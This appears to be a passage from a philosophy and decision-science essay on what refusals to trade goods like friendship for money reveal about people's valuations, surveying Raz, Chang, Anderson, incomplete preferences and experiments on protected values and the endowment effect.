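Raz grants that a complete ranking fits the refusals but denies that it represents people's "actual valuations". On his view, Maria thinks Tom and the money don't belong on the same list, even one with "no direct exchanges" at the top. The observer's ranking would then match every refusal but be wrong about how she regards the two goods.

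Another offer of the same kind can't settle who is right. Suppose someone raises the price for Tom to two million dollars, or offers a yacht. Maria would refuse under either explanation. If she has the ranking, she refuses because any direct exchange would put her in one of the two worst outcomes. If she thinks friends and money are incomparable, she refuses because accepting would express a view of Tom that she doesn't hold. Since the two explanations make each refusal equally likely, no number of refusals would change the odds between them. Accepting wouldn't settle it either, because the observer could add an exception to the ranking for very valuable offers, and Raz could say that Maria had never been the sort of friend who thinks friends and money are incomparable.

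Raz therefore relies instead on evidence about how people regard those who choose differently. If Maria thought that friendship was better than money, he argues, she would have to think that anyone who gives up friends for money "acts wrongly and against reason". Some people do think this, but he believes that most, on reflection, don't. They see such a person's life as poorer in some ways and richer in others, much like the life of someone who neglects a musical gift to pursue other goals.

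Chang doubts that people are so tolerant, or that they should be. Imagine someone who has the necessities of life but neither friends nor luxuries, and who has an equal chance of obtaining either. Choosing the luxuries looks like a mistake, and few of us would accept that choice as we might if the person had chosen communion with God. Choosing the friend might also be a mistake, for instance if the person already had a devoted family but no comforts.

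Her other reply is stronger. Raz allows that friendship and money can be incomparable from the point of view of people who take part in friendship, without being incomparable for everyone. If so, friendship can also be better than money from their point of view. Maria could then rank Tom above any sum without believing that people outside the practice are mistaken, so Maria's tolerance of them would not show whether she thinks friendship is better than money or incomparable with it.

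### Chang's objections

Suppose someone offers Maria one dollar for Tom, and she thinks, correctly, that he is worth more than a dollar. On Raz's view, this judgement disqualifies her from being Tom's friend. Chang finds that very hard to believe. If anything, a real friend would have to make this judgement. She also asks us to imagine someone who has never considered whether friendship and money are comparable. If she were now asked, it would be strange for her answer to determine whether all her past friendships had been real, especially as she might arrive at it by reading philosophy. A much better test is whether she would actually sell a friend for a dollar.

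Another objection is that incomparability is symmetric. If Tom is incomparable with the million, then the million is equally incomparable with Tom, so it is hard to see how believing this could express high regard for Tom and none for the money. People may think that a career as a lawyer is incomparable with one as a clarinettist, or chocolate mousse with cheese and crackers, without thereby expressing reverence for the clarinet or the mousse.

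Chang suspects that the argument relies on two senses of "incomparable". When a critic calls Maurizio Pollini's performance of the Chopin preludes incomparable, or says that there is no comparison between dinner at Le Cirque and dinner at McDonald's, the critic is making a comparison in which one side is far better. A belief that friendship is incomparable with money in this sense would express high regard for friendship, but it would be a belief that friendship is much better than money.

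"You can't put a price on friendship" is ambiguous in the same way. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) lists several ideas that philosophers have called incommensurability, including that no unit measures both goods, that one good can't make up for the loss of the other, and that any amount of one is better than any amount of the other. Maria could accept all three and still think that Tom is worth more than the money.

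Raz also says that friends would not even consider exchanging a friendship for money. Chang points out that this fits poorly with judging the two incomparable, since people normally reach that judgement by considering them. She therefore treats the two attitudes as alternatives. A refusal to consider such offers sounds right for close friends, but less so for someone Maria chats to at the bus stop. The refusal also implies nothing about comparative worth, since Maria might refuse to consider an offer simply because she had promised not to or had no time.

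This last point is a difficulty for Raz, and equally for anyone who wants to infer a ranking from the refusal. If Maria hung up before she heard the figure, she refused without comparing Tom with the money.

Chang goes further and objects to the view that people who participate in certain goods must not reason about those goods. She calls this a "black box" view and considers it morally dangerous.

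Chang seems to overreach here. Maria can decline to discuss offers of cash to end her friendship with Tom and still be open to good reasons for ending it, such as learning that he had been cruel to her.

Chang also questions whether people really refuse to trade in both directions. Friendship takes time and real concern for the other person, so people may refuse to buy friends only because they know that the seller can't deliver. Chang therefore imagines a bargain with God in which I give up my yacht and God alters the past so that someone and I have a history together as friends. She thinks a lonely person with plenty of possessions would accept, and should. People also trade money or possessions directly for other great goods when they can. Anyone would give up a toaster oven to save a life, and parents who pay for an adoption can love the child as much as any other parents do.

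A defender of Raz could answer that God's bargain is not the kind of direct exchange he had in mind, because the new friend receives no payment. Accepting the bargain is more like moving to a town where one hopes to make friends than like paying Tom $100 a week. This answer supports the claim that people won't pay their friends for friendship, but not the claim about incomparability, because someone who gladly gives up the yacht has apparently judged that a friendship is worth more.

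Chang tests the other half of Raz's evidence by imagining a job in the Australian outback that pays a million dollars for chopping down large weeds, but is certain to end a close friendship. Most people would see nothing wrong with considering the offer. Chang then supposes that the job involves no pleasure, no skill worth having and no useful knowledge, and finds no relevant difference left between it and a cash offer to end the friendship. She concludes that there is no rule against comparing friends with money in either case, though there may well be a rule against making the trade.

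Raz has a better answer to this than to the dollar example. Social conventions can give two acts different meanings even when they have the same results. A dinner guest can politely bring a $40 bottle of wine but not leave $40 on the table. So conventions could explain why people accept the job and refuse the cash, but they would explain it just as well whether everyone thought friendship better or worse than money. Raz is convincing about why the manner of an exchange matters, but much less convincing about what this implies for the worth of the things exchanged.

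### Anderson's version

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues for the same conclusion without making it relative to each person. She is a pragmatist about value and takes "this is good" to mean roughly that it is rational to adopt some favourable attitude towards the thing, such as love, respect or awe. She holds that a comparison between two goods is true only if it has some practical use, so goods are incomparable when there is no good reason to compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "indeterminate" would be more accurate, because on her view it is neither true nor false that one of them is better.

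Anderson describes several ways a comparison can be pointless. It may be silly or boring, like ranking all the works of art in the world. It may spoil a choice that is better left to whim, like how to spend a Sunday afternoon. Or the goods may play such different roles in our thinking that comparing them makes no sense. Suppose the only way to save your dying mother is to give up a friendship. Anderson thinks people would ask what they owe their mother and their friend, not which of the two has more value. Friends have a status that calls for a certain kind of treatment, whereas commodities have a weight that one can add up and maximise.

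Chang answers each point. The judge of a youth art contest may have to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti, even if the comparison sounds silly in the abstract. Someone free to choose a dessert on a whim can still have good reason to compare the nutritional content of the cake and the mousse. Comparing two goods requires neither a common unit nor a plan to maximise anything. For example, a friendship is better than a stick of bubble gum, although no unit measures both.

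These replies refute the general principle, because almost any comparison could be useful to somebody, but they don't affect Anderson's description of how people decide. If Maria decided to refuse the million by asking herself what she owed Tom, her choice followed from her view of her obligations. An observer who recorded it as a judgement of relative worth would be attributing to her a comparison she hadn't considered.

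### Worth more than any sum

Chang proposes that a close friendship is "emphatically better" than a sum of money. By Chang's definition, A is emphatically better than B if A beats B itself and also beats every other item of B's type that equals or surpasses B. If Tom is emphatically better than a million dollars, he is also better than two million, or a billion.

Emphatic betterness holds between particular goods, so only a sufficiently close friendship is better than any amount of money. Chang describes a friendship with her local butcher, in which they ask after each other's children and exchange forced pleasantries about the weather. This friendship has some value, but she would not say it is worth more than a million dollars.

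Finite values can represent a refusal to trade something at any price. Suppose x million dollars has a value of x/(x + 1). One million is then worth 0.5, ten million about 0.91, and no sum ever reaches 1. If Maria's friendship with Tom is worth 2 and her friendship with her butcher is worth 0.3, she would give up the friendship with the butcher for a million dollars but wouldn't give up the one with Tom for any sum. A system that learns reward functions could therefore represent her refusal without using infinite values.

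Maria can also use these numbers to decide which risks to take. If she weighs outcomes by their probability, a 1% chance of losing Tom lowers the expected value by 0.02, so she would accept that risk for a million dollars. Chang thinks people reason this way about higher goods. They cross busy roads to get a dessert, although they would never exchange the use of their legs for one. If so, an observer might learn how much Tom is worth to Maria from the risks she takes with the friendship, even though she turns down every offer for it. Raz would presumably reply that working late and missing Tom's birthday is an indirect exchange, and doesn't have the same meaning as selling the friendship.

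Baker (2008), in *What money can't buy*, also tries to keep Raz's insight while rejecting incomparability. He argues that we always compare things for some purpose, and that this purpose sets the standard for the comparison. A friend must recognise that the purpose of comparing possible actions is more general than gaining money. By that standard, a friend may do better to forgo a profitable act, however large the sum.

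Emphatic betterness explains why Maria won't sell her friendship with Tom, why she is indignant, and why the dollar case seems so easy. But it doesn't explain why she won't buy friendships, as she should if a close friendship is better than any sum of money. Chang replies that people do spend money on friendship, for instance by giving up a summer at a villa to be with a friend. They don't spend everything on it because they have other needs, and a good life contains a balance of goods. They may also have enough close friends already.

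This is sensible, but it doesn't explain why Maria is indignant at the man who wants $100 to be her friend. Someone who already had enough friends would decline politely. To explain the indignation, Chang needs something like Raz's point that paying a friend expresses the wrong attitude. That point is compatible with Chang's view of what friendship is worth, and the two together seem more plausible than either alone.

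### Neither better nor equal

Philosophers have a more general argument that sometimes neither of two goods is better, yet they aren't equally good either. Raz's example is a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career, say one with a higher salary, would be better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem to be, so the two careers can't be equally good.

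In its general form, the small-improvement argument is that if A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B aren't equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

Applied to Maria, the argument shows that she isn't indifferent between Tom and the million, because if she were, another dollar would be enough to change her mind. It can't show that she thinks them incomparable, because that also requires the premise that neither is better. Her refusals don't establish that premise, since she would refuse the extra dollar just as firmly if she thought Tom was better. In the careers example, the premise comes from the person's own judgement about the careers.

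Even where the premise is true, incomparability is only one explanation. The person may not know enough about the two careers to see which is better. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is. The 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes how the philosopher John Broome illustrates this vagueness. He holds the musical career fixed and lines up possible legal careers from dreadful to superb. The musical career is clearly better than the worst of these and clearly worse than the best. For the legal careers in the middle, he argues, it is neither true nor false that law is better, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

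Chang's explanation is that things can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a bad sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and then a series of slightly better sculptors leading up to Michelangelo. The bad sculptor is comparable with Mozart. Chang assumes that one small improvement can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Since neither is more creative and they don't seem exactly equal, they must be on a par. The weak point is the assumption about small improvements, because the same reasoning would show that a man who loses his hair one strand at a time never goes bald.

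Parity fits the careers better than it fits Tom and the money, since Chang would call Tom emphatically better. But the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity helps with Maria's case. He proposes that one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. Maria could then prefer Tom to any sum of money and still regard someone who prefers the money as equally reasonable. Raz thought that a very similar tolerance was evidence of incomparability. Ranking Tom above the money would describe Maria's preference correctly, but an observer who concluded that she thinks friendship is better than money would be wrong.

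### Keeping what one has

A two-way refusal might also come from incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options a person neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Suppose Maria gives up what she has only for something she prefers. If she has no preference between Tom and the million, she keeps whichever she starts with.

We can model this by scoring her options on two scales and assuming that she prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on both. Say Tom scores 30 on the first scale and 10 on the second, while each million dollars scores 10 on the first and 30 on the second. She then refuses to give up Tom for a million dollars, which scores lower on the first scale, or to spend a million she already has on a friendship like Tom's, which scores lower on the second. Adding $100,000 to the million changes its scores to 11 and 33, so she still keeps Tom.

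The rule protects her from a costly kind of mistake, though it may look like mere inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a musician who is willing to switch between careers whenever neither is better. She gives up music for a legal career slightly worse than the one she first turned down, and later gives up law for a musical career slightly worse than her original one. She then pays to get her original career back. Each step seemed reasonable, but she is back where she started with less money.

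Philosophers have given several reasons for keeping what one has already chosen. One is that constantly switching careers defeats the purpose of having one, and the same is surely true of friends. Broome holds that someone who chooses law over music has also decided against any worse musical career, so she should stick with law unless she is prepared to disown her first decision. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit to one by an act of will, and that this gives them a new reason to stay with it.

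The model handles the dollar case well, since Tom beats a dollar on both scales, but it explains too little about friendship. At $3 million, the money matches Tom on the first scale and beats him on the second, so Maria would sell him for anything more. She would also pay up to about $333,000 for a friend like him, because below that price the friendship does better on both scales. She refuses both to buy and to sell only between those two figures. Real people refuse to buy a friend for $100, and many say they wouldn't sell one at any price.

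Its prediction about large sums depends on how far apart the scales are. Grant (2014) argues, in a thesis on judicial reasoning, that even a large improvement to one of two incommensurable options may not make it the only correct choice. For instance, if money could never score more than 20 on the first scale, Maria would refuse any sum for Tom. An observer who saw only how she responded to offers for Tom could not then tell her from someone who thought him emphatically better.

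### Telling the explanations apart

People may also refuse for strategic reasons. Posner (1998) offers this kind of explanation in *Strategic Basis of Principled Behavior* as an alternative to the incommensurability thesis. Suppose Maria's other friends would trust her less if they heard that she had sold Tom. She would then have a reason to refuse, however much or little she valued him. But she would accept if the sum outweighed the loss of trust, and perhaps accept less if she could keep the sale secret.

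To separate these explanations, an observer could improve the offer, replace it with an indirect trade such as the distant job, or wait for a choice in which Maria can't keep what she has. Suppose a thief has emptied her account of a million dollars and sent Tom a vicious message in her name, and she has time to undo only one of these. Nobody is offering her an exchange, and if she does nothing she loses both.

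This forced choice separates the explanations better than any number of offers, but it may still not settle which one is right. If Maria rescues the friendship, that is strong evidence only against the idea that she would rather have the money. Someone who thinks the two are incomparable might also have rescued the friendship. To distinguish the remaining explanations, the observer would have to find out whether Maria thinks rescuing the money would have been a mistake.

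| Why Maria refuses both to sell and to buy | Sweetened offer for Tom | Distant, better-paid job | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She puts avoiding direct exchange first, then friendship, then money | Refuses any sum | Declines, unless a salary counts as a different good from cash | Saves the friendship |
| She puts avoiding direct exchange first, then money, then friendship | Refuses any sum | Accepts | Saves the money |
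| She believes friendship and money are incomparable (Raz) | Refuses any sum | May accept or decline | May save either, and sees neither choice as a mistake |
| She asks what she owes people and doesn't compare worth (Anderson) | Refuses while she has the obligation to Tom | Depends on whether leaving would wrong him | Depends on what she owes Tom and anyone who relies on the money |
| She thinks Tom emphatically better, and has other reasons not to buy friends (Chang) | Refuses any sum | Declines if she gains only luxuries, but may accept for other goods | Saves the friendship |
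| She regards the two as on a par and has committed herself to what she has | Refuses a small increase, and perhaps a large one | Declines while the commitment lasts | May save either, unless her commitment to Tom decides it |
| Her preferences are incomplete and she keeps what she has | Refuses a small increase, but may accept a large one | Declines unless the job is better on both scales | May save either, and a small bonus needn't change her choice |
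| She is protecting her reputation (Posner) | Accepts if the sum is large enough or the sale is secret | Accepts if she wants the money more and nobody would blame her | Saves what she wants more, unless others are watching |

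## What do experiments show about people who refuse at any price?

If Maria refuses a million dollars for Tom because her price is higher, an offer of two million should bring her a little closer to accepting. If she follows a rule against selling friends, the size of the offer shouldn't matter much. If she is only posturing, she should give in when someone presses her or when she stands to lose something by refusing. Psychologists have looked for these patterns in people's reactions to trades involving forests, children's lives and holy land, which many people say they would never make.

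Psychologists call values of this kind protected or sacred. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) proposed that these values come from rules about action, so people care about whether they take part in a transaction, not only about its results.

### A rule or a very high price?

Someone who thought forests were worth more than any sum of money, and who cared only about how much forest was left, should be willing to cut down one forest to save ten. But *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports that people who say no benefit could justify destroying a forest are less willing than others to do this. They also tend to think they shouldn't buy shares in a company that clears forests, even if the purchase would make no difference to the company.

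Baron and Leshner found a similar pattern among 63 people who answered eight questions of this sort. One asked how many deaths they would accept from a vaccine that would save 1,000 children from an epidemic but kill some other children. Participants who ruled out more kinds of harm "no matter how great the benefits" also accepted less harm on average to prevent greater harm (correlation −0.35). If they had simply valued children's lives very highly, they should have been the most willing to use the vaccine.

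Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave people environmental scenarios and found that protected values, which people refuse to trade at any price, were more often associated with a duty to act than with a ban on acting. The results also depend on how researchers ask. Using one method, *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* replicated the earlier finding that people with protected values care less than others about how much is at stake. With a second method, people with protected values seemed to care more than others. So an observer who knows that someone would never trade away a forest still doesn't know whether she would cut down one forest to save ten.

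### Why asking for a price gives offence

Fiske and Tetlock write in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it offensive when researchers ask them to put a monetary value on their children or friendships. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) connected this reaction to Raz's constitutive incomparability. They reasoned that if comparing a friend with money damages the friendship, people will condemn anyone who even considers such a trade, and more harshly the longer that person considers it.

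Researchers gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital manager who can spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he thought for a long time. The researchers combined several ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7. When Robert saved Johnny, outrage averaged 1.5 if he had decided quickly and 3.4 if he had thought for a long time. Other participants read a version in which Robert had one liver and two sick boys. In that version, outrage was lower after long thought (3.2) than after a quick decision (4.4).

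The participants evidently cared about how Robert made up his mind, and a record of his choice would leave that out. But this doesn't show that they thought a child's life and a million dollars were incomparable. A man who takes a long time to decide seems to find the choice close, and people who think Johnny's life is worth vastly more than new equipment would be appalled by that. Chang, who thinks a close friendship is better than any sum of money, could explain the result as easily as Raz could.

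Participants were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign after reading about the hospital's money than after reading about the two boys. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, meaning that people try to restore their moral standing after merely thinking about a forbidden trade. They admit that the story may simply have convinced participants that hospitals needed more help.

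In another experiment, they recruited 127 students from political groups and analysed those with a consistent ideology. Trades such as buying votes, organs or adoption rights produced far more outrage than ordinary purchases such as a house (4.5 against 2.7). Hardly any of these transactions bothered the libertarians, while the Marxists objected even to some ordinary purchases. There were only 12 libertarians and 14 Marxists, but the result fits Raz's claim that a community's conventions determine which exchanges are insulting.

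All this evidence concerns what people say about imaginary cases. Tetlock and colleagues note that a community's declared values are expressed preferences, which its members' choices may contradict. In *The Price of Friendship*, Johar also criticises such research for relying on scenarios, because people may react differently when dealing with each other in person.

In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues studied purchases for weddings and funerals. When an item symbolised love, people tended to choose a more expensive, better version over a cheaper one that they found equally appealing. They also searched less for low prices and were less willing to haggle. An observer who saw a widower buy an expensive coffin without asking about the others might conclude that he cared a great deal about coffins, when his choice may have reflected his love for his wife.

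### How firmly people refuse

People can easily say that no benefit would be great enough when nobody has suggested one. Baron and Leshner compare this to agreeing that all apples are red without thinking of green ones. They read 50 students a list of 13 acts, such as felling an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. On average, the students called 57% of the acts unacceptable whatever the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would make each act they had refused acceptable. They thought of one for about half of their refusals but withdrew only about 10% of their refusals.

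A later experiment with a control condition produced a larger effect. After participants tried to think of exceptions, the share of harms they ruled out fell from 48% to 34%, while it barely changed for harms they hadn't been asked to reconsider. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems overstated, since most of the refusals remained after participants looked for exceptions.

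Refusals weakened more when the harm became unlikely. In a further experiment, 49 people imagined that they were regulators deciding whether to approve a new type of wheat. For example, it might cut child malnutrition but could also wipe out a wild plant. Some said they would not accept any chance of a given harm. Yet when the benefit was certain, they approved the wheat 43% of the time if the chance of that harm was one in ten million, and 7.5% of the time if it was one in ten. Among people who hadn't ruled out the harm, approval fell from 86% to 34%.

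This is strong evidence against the idea that a protected value is literally infinite. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues also doubt the idea on conceptual grounds. If losing a plant species were infinitely bad, even a one-in-ten-million chance of losing it would be infinitely bad, and no finite benefit could justify taking that chance.

Baron and Leshner therefore suggest asking people about small risks and scaling up. Suppose someone will accept a one-in-ten-million risk to a species for $10 but not for less. Multiplying by ten million gives a price of $100 million for the species. Baron and Leshner recognise that this calculation is meaningless if she treats such a small risk as zero, so they ran another experiment in which they varied the probability and number of harms, such as extinctions. Both made as much difference to people's answers about protected values as to their answers about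 other values, so rounding small risks down to zero is unlikely to fully explain their answers.

These results support Chang's claim that people take small risks with things they would never sell. They don't show that people would accept the scaled-up price. Maria might follow the rule "never sell a friend, and don't worry about remote dangers". Multiplying would then give a figure for Tom that is irrelevant to what she would do.

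People also found ways to decide when two protected values conflicted. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being a president who had to cut government programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. When people had said that neither programme in a pair should be cut, they still gave one priority 53% of the time, about as often as for ordinary programmes. But in 23% of these cases they also said that such choices can always be avoided.

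How a trade is described also matters. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept trading a sacred value for money once someone presents the trade as routine, or as a choice between two sacred values. For example, if Robert's equipment would save other children, he is weighing lives against lives.

People who gave way may have sincerely accepted a rule without considering its exceptions, as most people do with a rule against lying. Giving way therefore doesn't show that they were only posing. Negotiators sometimes claim to have sacred values as a ploy, but the participants in these experiments had nothing to gain by it.

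### When a better offer makes things worse

Participants in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict have far more at stake than American students answering questions about forests. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All of them opposed the concessions in these deals. Some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, said that no benefit to their people could ever justify the concession. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

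In each group, a random third considered a basic deal. For instance, some settlers considered giving up 99% of the West Bank in return for a peace treaty. Another third considered the same deal with an added benefit, such as a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The remaining third considered the basic deal with a symbolic sacrifice by the other side instead of the added benefit. In the settlers' deal, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

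The added benefit made people who weren't absolutists less hostile to the deal, as one would expect of people who would accept a large enough offer. But it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic sacrifices reduced both reactions. Among absolutist students, for example, a concession by Israel roughly halved the odds of intense anger.

Raz's account of what cash expresses fits the absolutists' bad reaction to extra money better than two other explanations. On his account, the payment would turn a painful concession into a sale, and a larger payment would make this harder to ignore. A very high price can't explain the reaction. Neither can a simple rule against giving up the land, because someone following such a rule should be equally opposed with or without the money.

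These results have other possible explanations. The absolutists may have taken the money as a sign that somebody expected the deal to go badly for them. Ginges and colleagues designed the symbolic sacrifices to have no practical value, but a formal promise to drop a claim might still help in a later dispute. They did check that these sacrifices hadn't made participants more confident that the deal would work.

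More recent results from the same conflict are less discouraging about practical benefits. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* found that representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals included benefits for daily life, such as freedom of movement. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the samples represented whole populations rather than absolutists, and offering freedom of movement is very different from offering cash. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on committed fighters, still warns that attempts to buy them off could backfire.

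### Surveys that ask for a price

Governments often commission surveys to estimate how much a forest or river is worth in money. The surveys ask people how much they would pay to protect it or how much compensation they would accept for losing it. Some respondents give what researchers call protest answers. They refuse to answer, say they would pay nothing because the polluter should pay, or say that no compensation would be enough. Taken literally, an offer of nothing means that the forest is worthless to them, and a refusal of any compensation means that it is infinitely valuable. The same person can give both answers, much as Maria refuses both to buy friends and to sell them.

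Protest answers make it hard to calculate an average. Suppose 99 people would each accept $50 for the loss of a forest and one person would refuse any sum. The average is infinite if the analyst takes her at her word and $50 if the analyst leaves her out. Baron and Leshner describe how survey designers treat refusals as a technical problem and try to solve it by asking people whether they would accept a particular amount. This produces usable data, but if she says no to $1,000 because she objects to selling forests, the analyst will record that her price is above $1,000, even though she rejects the idea of setting a price.

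People also resist trades when no principle is involved. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered them a swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had, although students who could choose freely between the two split almost evenly. A year later, Knetsch, Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler set up a market for mugs at Cornell University. Students who had received a mug typically wanted $5.25 for it, while those without one offered less than $3. Economists call this the endowment effect, and usually explain it by saying that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

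Like Maria, Knetsch's students refused to trade in both directions, but presumably none of them thought mugs and chocolate were incomparable. So a refusal to trade in both directions is weak evidence for Raz's view unless something else about the refusal also supports it.

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler doubted that the effect had much to do with ownership. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the procedure and were haggling, with sellers asking for more and buyers offering less than the mug was worth to them. In 2005 they explained the procedure carefully, let people practise for real money and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared. In later work they also eliminated the reluctance to swap by changing how they handed out the goods and collected the choices. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden then used a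 similar procedure and found that the gap persisted for lottery tickets.

The dispute isn't over, but both sides agree that how an experimenter sets up a trade can change a mug's apparent value. Neither side's explanation applies very well to Maria, because the mug owners willingly named a price, and it was only a few dollars more than buyers would pay.

### People who have no preference

Maria may have no preference between Tom and the money, and may just be keeping what she has. An ordinary experiment would miss this because it makes everyone choose. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, gave people a way to say they had no preference. Participants compared simple bets, such as one that paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. A computer used their answers to estimate their preferences, then chose for them in a question they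 had never seen. If they said they didn't know which bet they preferred, the computer ignored that comparison.

In the main sample, 39% of people said this at least once, but only in about 3% of all comparisons. When the bets were more complex, 76% of people said it at least once. When the same people had to choose every time, their choices formed many more cycles, and 95% of them reversed at least one preference they had stated when free not to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as a sign of incomplete preferences that people didn't report, though they accept that some may be mistakes.

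Some reversals may also come from indifference. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let 138 people pick as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most chose almost as consistently as textbook theory requires, but were indifferent between at least some of the goods.

Other researchers have looked for incomplete preferences by letting people avoid choosing. In 2006 Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let participants postpone their choices. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, also let people defer, and found that for most of those who deferred, incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation did. But people may also put off a choice because they like to keep their options open or expect to learn more.

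Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, let people leave the choice to chance instead. About half of the participants made choices that don't fit the usual models of complete preferences. Some may have left the choice to chance because they like to hedge, so the researchers also asked what participants would pay to have the choice made at random. Someone who wants to hedge should pay a little for this, but someone who can't decide has no reason to.

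In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) argue that these designs leave too many other explanations open, and that participants in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment had no strict incentive to answer truthfully. In their own experiment, they showed 218 people pairs of shapes and offered bets on which shape was larger. For each bet, participants said what chance of winning in a lottery would be just as good, and they could give a range, such as 45% to 55%. If the lottery's chance fell inside the range, a coin toss decided whether they received the bet or the lottery.

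Suppose someone gives that range for both shapes. When the lottery has a 55% chance of winning, she has then chosen a coin toss between the lottery and the left-hand bet instead of the lottery alone, and has done the same for the right-hand bet. If another coin toss decides which of these two gambles she gets, half the time she gets the lottery, and half the time she gets one of the two bets at random, which has a 50% chance of winning whichever shape is larger. Her overall chance of winning is 52.5%, which is worse than the lottery's 55%. Yet if she simply likes to hedge, she should think this combination at least as good as the lottery, because she thought so of both its parts.

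To avoid this contradiction, the upper ends of her two ranges must add up to no more than 100%. When participants gave a range, the upper ends added up to 126% on average. Halevy and colleagues also tested much more permissive models of complete preferences, and 73% of participants violated even these at least once.

They also found a difference between being indifferent and being unable to compare. Participants were about equally good at picking the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles. But they put the chances at exactly 50–50 half the time for the squares and only 18% of the time for the rectangles, which differ in both height and width. They were much more likely to give a range for the rectangles. Choosing between careers is presumably more like judging the rectangles. But everyone in the experiment wanted the same prize and was unsure only about the facts, so the experiment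 can't establish that people find different values incomparable.

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, make the much broader claim that no common scale of value underlies everyday choices. Suppose a university is choosing between two job candidates, one with a better publication record and one who is a better teacher. Walasek and Brown think the university can compare them as researchers or as teachers, but there is no further scale of "academic quality" on which to weigh one strength against the other.

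They argue that people must then rely on rankings, which can lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose a university is comparing three candidates. On research, Anna ranks first, Ben second and Carla third. On teaching the order is Ben, Carla, Anna, and on administration it is Carla, Anna, Ben. If the university prefers whoever ranks higher on at least two of the three counts, it will choose Anna over Ben, Ben over Carla, and Carla over Anna, and no single ranking fits all three choices.

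Walasek and Brown concede that they can't prove there is no common scale. They argue that many puzzling inconsistencies would be less surprising if there were none. They also leave aside gambles and taboo trade-offs, so their argument doesn't support the experiments on bets or Raz's claims about friendship.

### What a single refusal leaves open

People who can't rank two options tend to hesitate. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants were slowest when they reported having no preference, and Halevy and colleagues also found longer response times when people's answers didn't fit the usual models. But Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, found that sacred values can make a decision easier, even when it is upsetting. If Maria hung up at once, she was probably following a rule or thought the answer was obvious.

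A record only of her refusal would show none of this. It would rule out little more than the possibility that she wants the money more and doesn't mind how she gets it. Raising the offer to two million would help only if the observer noticed how she reacted. If the larger offer made her angrier, a high price would be a poor explanation for her refusal, but an observer who wrote down only "refused" both times would have no record of that evidence.

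## What can be inferred from a choice made under a social rule?

Suppose Maria is at a dinner party, and the fruit basket reaches her with one apple in it. She would enjoy the apple, but she takes nothing because a polite guest leaves the last one. At another dinner a week later, the basket holds two apples and she takes one. Sen (1993) used this example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* to attack the standard tests of consistency. A single choice, such as Maria's refusal to sell Tom, always fits some ranking, but no ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits her choices at the two dinners, though both were sensible.

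### The last apple

Maria made these two choices:

- From {nothing, apple}, she chose nothing.
- From {nothing, apple, another apple}, she chose the first apple.

Maria's two choices break the contraction condition, which requires her to pick the first apple again when only the second apple is removed from the menu of three. They also break the weak axiom, because she chose the apple over nothing from one menu and did the reverse from the other. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) note in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* that such a pair of choices violates most of the usual consistency conditions, including one that economists named after Sen.

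Sen concluded that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused". In his view, nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Someone who knows only what was in the basket and what Maria took would have to call her irrational, because they don't know the rule that explains her behaviour.

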